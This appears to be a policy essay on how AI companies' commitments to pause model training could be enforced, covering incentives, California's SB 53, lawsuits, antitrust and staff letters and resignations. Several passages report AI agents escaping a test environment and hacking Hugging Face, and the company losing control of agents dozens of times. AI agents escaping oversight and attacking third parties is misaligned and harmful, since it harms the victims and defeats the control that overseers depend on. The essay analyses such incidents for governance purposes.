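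The prospectus also helps explain why a delay might be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a new model earns most of its money in its first six months, a delay of six weeks takes up nearly a quarter of that period. Anthropic has also committed to paying at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, however well the business does. The company described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier.

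Not pausing also has costs. Anthropic told investors that it might discover dangerous abilities only after releasing a model, and might then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). An executive who thinks only about money should weigh the cost of a delay against the cost of a recall and the chance of needing one.

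These warnings make a pause a little easier for the directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes Anthropic's warning that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". An investor who bought shares after that warning can hardly claim that a costly pause surprised him, but the company didn't promise him a pause either. Thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as making clear that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The second claim looks too strong, because Anthropic announced its six-week delay at the end of November without waiting for its competitors.

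*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, although Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models. This is weak evidence that shareholders will not always object to a pause, because it covers one day's trading in a company that had been listed for less than two weeks, and the price might have risen for other reasons.

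### How large a penalty has to be

A simple game shows why a penalty large enough to sustain a pause in one situation can be too small in another. Suppose two companies have each promised to pause, and each must now decide whether to pause or race ahead. The invented numbers below represent how good each outcome is for the first company. The second company faces the same choice with the same payoffs.

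| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | −10 |
| Company races | 6 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 6 rather than 4 if the rival pauses, and 0 rather than −10 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma with two players.

Suppose a company that breaks its promise suffers a penalty, such as a fine, lost customers or the departure of valuable staff. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4 and racing is worth 6 minus the penalty, so pausing is better if the penalty is above 2. If the rival races, the company loses 10 by pausing and only the penalty by racing, so pausing is better only if the penalty is above 10.

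With a penalty between 2 and 10, each company wants to do whatever the other does, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *q* be the probability that the rival pauses and *p* the penalty. On average, the company gets 4*q* − 10(1 − *q*) by pausing and 6*q* − *p* by racing. Pausing is better when *q* is greater than (10 − *p*)/8. With a penalty of 5, the company should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 62.5% likely to do the same. With a penalty of 8, a probability above 25% is enough. Outside inspectors who could confirm that the rival had stopped would therefore partly substitute for a heavier penalty.

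This also explains the appeal of an escape clause that lets a company race without penalty whenever its rival races. With such a clause, the promise never requires the company to pause alone, and a penalty just above 2 is enough to make the promise credible. But the promise then has no effect when only one company is willing to stop. Anthropic's current policy includes a commitment of this type. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will match their standard and delay its own work until it does. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition is met.

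The game leaves out the public, for whom a race between two companies might be far worse than 0. It also treats a company as one person. A penalty of 11 paid by the company should be enough to sustain even a lone pause, but it may have little effect if the executive who decides expects to leave before the company pays, or to earn a large bonus by launching the model first.

The payoffs can also change. If customers or investors reward a company for its caution, the penalty for pausing alone may be much smaller than 10. The penalty for a short delay may also be small, although Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A heavy penalty is most plausible when the pause is long and rivals are sure to exploit it.

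### What staff stand to lose as shareholders

AI companies pay many of their employees partly in shares, so these employees have a financial stake in a pause even if they have no say in it. Suppose an engineer has been granted 20,000 shares worth $80 each, or $1.6 million in total. She owns half now and will receive the other half only if she stays two more years. If the company paused and its share price fell by 10%, her grant would lose $160,000 in value.

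If instead she refused to work on the forbidden run and the company dismissed her, she would forfeit the 10,000 shares she has not yet received, worth $800,000. That is five times what a company-wide pause would cost her. So she has some financial reason to hope the company will not pause, but a much stronger one not to refuse on her own. An engineer who wants the training to stop therefore has a financial motive to persuade a director to halt it, and to keep restarting the machines in the meantime.

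The founders' stakes are much larger. Financial Express reports that Amodei kept about 237 million shares after the offering, counting some options. At $80 a share, they would be worth about $19 billion, so a 10% fall would cost him $1.9 billion on paper. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If he keeps that pledge, his own part of the loss would be about $380 million, and charities would bear the rest. He would still have billions of dollars, so he may not care much about this loss. He might care more about losing influence over how AI develops, and the pledge would not reduce that loss.

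Shares give their owners a reason to avoid disasters, but not a strong enough one. If a pause would certainly reduce the share price by 10%, while continuing would risk an accident that made the shares worthless, someone who cared only about the value of her shares would want to continue as long as the risk was below 10%. Most people would find a 9% chance of catastrophe intolerable, but the share price reflects only what the company would lose, not what everyone else would. An engineer who owns shares could also be among the victims, and this may matter more to her than her shares do.

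All these sums would change sign if investors welcomed the pause, as they seem to have done in November. A 10% rise in the share price would make the engineer $160,000 richer, but the shares she would forfeit by refusing to work would also rise in value, from $800,000 to $880,000. A company could remove that deterrent by promising that employees will keep their unvested shares if it dismisses them for refusing work that its own safety framework forbids. It would then need someone other than the chief executive to decide whether the framework forbade the work.

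## What courts, regulators and outside evaluators can enforce

Outsiders have no way to enforce most of the safety promises that AI companies have made. A California law has partly changed this for the largest developers since January 2026, and prosecutors and campaigners are also trying to use much older laws. Nearly all of these legal options target companies rather than the people who work there.

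### Pledges that nobody can enforce

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to have outsiders test models before release and to protect unreleased weights from theft. None was a promise to pause, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each of the sixteen signatories had published by the end of 2024.

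OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was about 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another.) They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and OpenAI got no credit for this.

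A zero meant only that the researchers had found no public evidence. A company might protect its weights well and publish little about how, since the details could help a thief. Companies that make no images or audio also got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct, and they are now almost two years old. Later checks have been narrower. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has compared OpenAI's 2026 releases with the company's own policies and alleges several breaches. A pause would be harder to check than most of these commitments, because a company can publish test results but cannot easily show outsiders that it is not training a model.

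On 29 September 2026 six companies signed another voluntary document, this time with President Trump. The signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment;
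- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers is a promise to stop training, even if the auditor finds that the controls have failed.

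*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* explains the phrase as meaning that political and reputational pressure backs the commitment, but such pressure makes a promise binding in practice rather than morally.

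Gilbert might add that the six executives bound themselves to one another, since each of them, unlike their engineers, openly expressed readiness in front of the others.

A government can also get a company to limit access to a model without a law or a promise. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that the White House had no specific authority to block the model. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that might have damaged its already poor relationship with the government.

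### Suing over a broken promise

A published safety policy is not normally a contract, because the company asks for nothing in return and nobody accepts an offer. A large customer could negotiate a pause clause in its contract with the company and sue if the company breached it. But courts usually award money for a breach rather than order a company to do what it promised, and the customer could waive the clause at any time.

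American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract. The person suing must show that the company should have expected someone to rely on the promise, that she did rely on it, and that it would be unjust not to enforce it. A cloud provider that rented the company more chips because it expected a pause might sue on these grounds, as might a recruit who turned down a better-paid job. An escape clause would weaken both cases, since it is hard to reasonably rely on a promise the company has reserved the right to set aside. A member of the public who only felt safer because of the promise would have no case.

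Even if staff have a good claim, the company may be able to withdraw the promise. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had promised its managers job security unless a change materially affected its business plan, but later dropped the policy without showing that any such change had happened. The California Supreme Court allowed this because the promise had no fixed end, the company had kept it for a reasonable time and given reasonable notice, and the managers lost no benefits they had already earned. A pause policy that applies until further notice looks rather similar.

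### Misleading the public or investors

A regulator can act against a company that misled people about a pause, even if the company didn't owe anyone a pause. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law nationally, has long treated breaking a privacy policy as deception. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the state's attorney general sue a business for unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices. Private citizens can sue under the same law only if they have lost money or property.

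These laws are suited to a company that advertises its pause policy while training past the threshold, but not to one that openly repeals the policy, unless that company never intended to keep it.

California tried this approach on 16 November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape, although it had assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state also calls the unsafe testing a public nuisance, meaning conduct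 that harms a whole community. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of those incidents as violations, each defendant would pay $200,000. A court might instead count each person OpenAI misled, and the fines could then be far larger.

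The fine in California's case against OpenAI may matter less than two other possible benefits. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could reveal what happened. A settlement might prevent both. The state is suing OpenAI's foundation and its business, along with 100 placeholders for parties it may name later. So far it has not named any employee or director.

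Once a company lists its shares, as Anthropic did in November, investors can also sue over false statements. If the offering documents contained a false statement that mattered to the price, people who bought the shares can seek compensation without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They can sue the company, its directors and the executives who signed the documents, though the directors and executives can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. For later statements, investors must show that whoever made them knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

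A securities fraud suit is one of the few ways a broken safety promise could cost a director her own money. But it protects investors from overpaying for their shares and does not protect the public from a dangerous model. If the company secretly trained past its pause threshold and the share price never fell, investors would have no loss to recover.

### Duties to a charity or a public purpose

Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. They must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Three engineers who each owned 10,000 shares of a listed company at $80 would qualify, since their holdings would be worth $2.4 million. But they would probably lose, because the law protects directors' balancing decisions much as the business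 judgment rule does. They would have a better chance if the directors had never considered the public purpose.

Charities answer mainly to state attorneys general, so OpenAI had to negotiate its 2025 restructuring with two of them. Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued as a donor to hold it to its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. A claim like his depends on what the charity's leaders and the donor understood the money to be for. A donor could use such a claim to enforce a pause commitment only if the pause had been one of the terms of the gift. Most of the people a dangerous model might harm have given OpenAI no money, so they could not sue as donors.

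### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about those frameworks or about how they manage catastrophic risks. It applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using very large amounts of computing power. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine for one violation would be less than a day's revenue.

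SB 53 does not require the framework to include a pause commitment, and a company that has included one may remove it. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that repeals its commitment the night before its model crosses the threshold therefore commits no breach, and the public might not find out for a month. If the board repeals the commitment a week after the model crosses the threshold, the company has been in breach for that week. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarized the law as letting a company choose its own plan, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

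A company can also limit its legal exposure by keeping some promises out of the document it writes to comply with the law. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the legal duty to comply covers only the framework, a promise made only in the policy might not be enforceable under SB 53. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to what the company says about the policy.

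New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers in New York will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and these could uncover breaches that the attorney general would otherwise never hear about.

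European law gives companies less freedom to choose their own standard. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their frameworks contain. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet this duty. Companies that sign the code write a framework, send it to the EU's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must act, for example by withholding the model.

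A signatory can amend its own framework but not the Act. Breaching the code may be evidence that a company has breached the Act, but it is not an offence in itself. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model in the European market.

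### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The first public accusation came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, and concerned OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's "high" threshold for hacking ability but treated it as if it had. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

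OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Critics thought that the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have changed it before the release if it meant something else. The dispute is about whether OpenAI was interpreting its promise or rewriting it. A pause clause with words like "adequate safeguards" would be open to the same dispute.

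In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of further breaches (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had adopted a second document in May, its Frontier Governance Framework, under which it would give each new model a risk level in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project could find no such levels for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account in Capital. OpenAI had assessed those models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no separate category for loss of control. OpenAI says it complied with the law.

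In February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In November, it sued OpenAI on two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, both long-established parts of California law. The office plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It may need them to understand a company's tests well enough to prove that a model crossed a threshold.

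### Lawsuits that could force a pause

A court could make a company pause even if it had never promised to. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's unfair competition laws and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

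The nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it spent its own resources responding to the conduct it complains about. The nonprofits must then persuade a judge to halt an industry because of harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. Another nonprofit may have an easier time with a narrower case. It sued OpenAI in September over the attack on Hugging Face, under a state law against computer intrusion, and argued that the agents' autonomy is not a defence for OpenAI.

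These suits depend on danger or past harm rather than on a broken pause commitment. A commitment could still help the people suing, because American courts often accept a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care would have required. This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments or no commitment at all.

### What an employee may refuse or report

SB 53 fines the developer, so an engineer who continues a forbidden training run would not have to pay. Employees are personally liable for crimes and civil wrongs they commit, and a manager's order is generally no defence. Someone who deliberately used an AI agent to break into another company's servers could go to prison. Restarting a machine during a training run is not normally a crime, even if the run violates company policy.

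An employee has a duty to follow only lawful instructions, and the engineer can argue under SB 53 that the order to continue is unlawful. If the framework forbids the run and the law requires the company to follow its framework, the chief executive is ordering her to help the company break the law. Her employer is not allowed to punish her for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a statute.

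However, a California appeal court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that an employee who refuses to take part in an activity must show that it would actually have broken the law. The engineer would be risking her job on her reading of a document that her employer wrote and might read differently.

Reporting the run is safer, because an employee who tells a government agency, or a manager with the power to investigate, needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law. SB 53 also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would cover the head of safety but probably not the engineer. Neither protection generally covers an employee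 who goes straight to a journalist.

Continuing to work also carries a legal risk. A California employer must cover the losses an employee incurs by obeying its instructions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. An engineer who suspects that a training run is illegal but keeps it going could therefore lose this protection.

The contractor has less protection than either of them because these laws mainly govern how employers treat their own employees. Even an engineer who wins her case would receive compensation or her job back, perhaps years after the company had finished training the model.

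### When rivals agree to pause together

A company can pause on its own without difficulty under antitrust law, but an agreement among competitors to pause together raises a problem. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to limit what they produce is one of the clearest violations, and a joint delay of new models could look like such an agreement.

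Safety may not be a good defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies could argue that their agreement was different because it concerned the danger of the product rather than its price, but they might lose.

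Executives who agree with competitors to limit output can face up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue the companies for three times their losses. Prosecutors seem unlikely to pursue a sincere safety agreement, especially one the government encouraged. Still, an executive who negotiates a joint pause might face greater personal legal risk than one who breaks his own company's promise to pause.

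Amodei has proposed that the government give leading developers an antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one before addressing safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver" (Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). His objection has some merit because large companies could set standards that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet.

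Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Courts tend to treat common safety standards more leniently than agreed limits on output. A standard requiring developers to protect a model's weights before training it would make any developer without that protection wait, but the companies would not have to agree on a date to stop. A company that fears being the only one to pause would find such a standard less reassuring than hearing directly from its rivals that they will stop too. But an exchange of such assurances is what an antitrust prosecutor would look for.

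### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can provide some of that reassurance. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six people from METR had received this access. Anthropic can require them to make narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

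Outside evaluators cannot order a pause, but if their access covers the training run, they can find out whether it has stopped. Their reports could also help an attorney general prove a breach of the company's framework without relying on an employee who is willing to risk her job. If publication is delayed until after a six-week run has finished, the report can't help anyone stop it.

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, warned that until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to, independent auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". The company chooses who comes in and what they may examine, and can presumably end the arrangement if it is voluntary. In November Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third-party organisations, which goes further than the accord he had signed in September,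 as Scripps News reported. If the law required such testing, a company about to breach its pause commitment could not avoid scrutiny by dismissing the evaluators.

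## What staff say and what they do

Outside evaluators can report that a company is still training a forbidden model, but the training continues only if staff keep working on it. In 2026 many staff said publicly that AI development might have to slow down, and a few resigned. Leaving a job is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, so their actions are better evidence than their statements of whether they would uphold a pause.

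### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems might soon do much of the work of AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

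The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point, and they did not promise to do anything themselves. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause.

Reuters reported more than 1,100 signatures on the list's first day in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and Willison later recorded 1,324. The signers included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, a recruiter and an account executive. When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous.

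The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count that compares the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The Google figure is rough, because some of the signatories worked in other parts of Google. An employee who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it, or preferred to stay out of politics. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the list is a poor guide to what ordinary engineers think.

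Signing also took little courage at some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her chief executive, so her signature is weak evidence that she would refuse if he ordered her to continue a forbidden training run.

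The cautious wording attracted more signatures but made each one less informative about what the signer believed. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt development of superintelligent AI, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to human extinction. Thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but defends it because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to act.

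Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reports that John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge is one of Gilbert's conditions for a joint commitment, but these signatories expressed readiness, at most, for an effort to build tools for slowing down. An engineer could sign the letter and return to AI development the next day without breaking any commitment. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who was presumably still looking for big improvements in training, wrote that he used to wish they were easier to find and now partly wished they were harder.

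### What staff tell reporters and researchers

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on a sharper disagreement inside Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

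These positions call for different pause commitments. A promise to hold back new models from release would satisfy someone who wanted to keep them inside the company, but not someone who thought training them was already too dangerous. Anthropic's spokesperson seemed to agree with the second person on this point, telling Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Two dozen people are fewer than 0.2% of the roughly 16,000 employees the two companies had on LinkedIn in July, and some of Mills's sources worked elsewhere. Alarmed people also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Her report is good evidence that the disagreement exists and extends to training, but not of how many employees are on each side.

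Nobody appears to have published a survey of randomly chosen AI company staff about pausing. In 2023, researchers sent a questionnaire to 92 leading experts from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and 51 replied. On average, they agreed with all 50 of its proposals for AI developers, including pausing development of a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the experts were hand-picked, and it is easier to agree that companies should pause than to agree to stop one's own work.

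Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers were split over whether regulators should set "red lines" that developers may not cross, but almost all favoured more transparency. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the incidents that alarmed so many staff the following summer. Interviewing 25 people can show why researchers disagree, but the proportions could easily be different among the thousands of employees who weren't interviewed.

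### How OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had said it would hire them. Ilya Sutskever signed too, although he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

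The board was entitled to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff, and Microsoft's offer let them leave together without losing their careers. A board that ordered a long pause could face the same threat if its researchers wanted to continue and a rival offered to hire them all. The rival would then gain time and expertise. If the rivals had paused too, the researchers would have nowhere better to go.

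The 700 employees who signed said only that they might resign, and they never had to, so it is unclear how many would have left. Colleagues could see who had signed, which put pressure on those who hadn't. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal endangered that sale. Their loyalty to him may have been sincere, but it coincided with their financial interests. Employees who supported a pause would usually be acting against theirs.

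Staff have also pressed companies to give up profitable work, with mixed results. Google declined to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon in 2018, after employees protested and some resigned. In 2026 about 600 employees signed a petition against another military deal, but Google went ahead with it, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*. Google DeepMind's British staff then voted to unionise, and some employees considered "research strikes", refusing to work on particular projects. A research strike comes much closer to a pause than a petition does, because employees who object to the work stop doing it.

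### Resigning while the work continues

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligent AI that could improve itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares. Giving up those shares makes his resignation more convincing than a signature, although he still had shares in OpenAI.

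Coxon resigned to protest the AI race, not to enforce an existing pause commitment, and he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he was optimistic about agreements between American companies to slow down, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

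Coxon's departure probably did very little to slow the work directly. Anthropic had thousands of other employees, and OpenAI had begun training a model much more powerful than Astra on 28 August (Fortune, 2026). But his message drew more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Staff at several companies urged their executives to pause, and one Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public" (The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026)). Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for slower progress and promised to let independent evaluators into Anthropic.

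It is hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei gave two other reasons for his new caution, AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Coxon's resignation worked better than earlier ones, so judging resignations by it would overstate their usual effect. The earlier ones attracted much less attention. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 why he had left OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril.

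Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed with much of what Coxon wrote but stayed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Kutz's complicity principle counts against staying if the work is wrong, although it applies less clearly to someone whose job is to find a model's faults. Collins's principle gives Hubinger a reason to stay, since he can press the company from inside to do better.

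Bloggers have had much the same argument about staff in general. Scott Alexander opposes a strategy he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), under which worried employees should quit even if the race will continue without them. According to thezvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that without one the companies will need as many people as possible who take the danger seriously. Thezvi replies that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that quitting loudly has plainly worked.

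How resignations affect a pause commitment depends largely on who leaves. If an engineer who would have refused to work on a forbidden run resigns a year before it starts, her replacement may do the work without hesitation. If someone like Coxon leaves, the company loses a person who was improving its models, and the public learns something about what the company's staff believe. After leaving, neither can report a breach from the inside.

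### A pledge that takes effect only if enough others join

An engineer who stops alone may lose her job without slowing the work, but the result could be different if researchers at every leading company stopped together. A proposal for a conditional pledge circulated in May 2026. Each researcher would promise to stop work on making models more capable for a set number of months, but only if enough researchers at the other companies made the same promise. They could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. Its author wanted comments and was not in a position to organise the pledge.

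Suppose three companies each have 100 researchers, and the pledge takes effect once at least 40 at each company have signed. At company A 70 people sign, at B 55, and at C 39. Over half of all the researchers have signed, but nobody has to stop because C is one signature short. If one more person at C signs, all 165 signatories have to stop at once.

The threshold applies to each company separately. If the pledge needed only 120 signatures in total, the 125 at A and B would be enough even if nobody at C had signed, and C could then overtake the other two while their researchers were on leave. With a separate threshold, no company's staff have to stop unless many of their competitors' staff stop too, so signing is much less risky than resigning.

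The separate threshold also lets a single company's staff block the whole pledge. The proposal suggested seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each had a 70% chance of reaching its threshold, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would reach it is about 8%. With three companies it would be 34%. An event like the attack on Hugging Face would probably lead more staff to sign at every company at once, which would improve these odds somewhat. Leaving out the Chinese companies would also improve them, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign.

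Even a pledge that took effect might only slow the work. If exactly 40 of a company's 100 researchers signed, the other 60 would keep working. If only 71% of the signatories kept their word, as in the experiment in which groups drew lots to decide who would pay, about 28 would stop and 72 would continue. The company would slow more if those 28 had skills that were hard to replace. Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that researchers have great leverage now but are working to make themselves obsolete, and a pledge would lose much of its force once AI systems could do their jobs.

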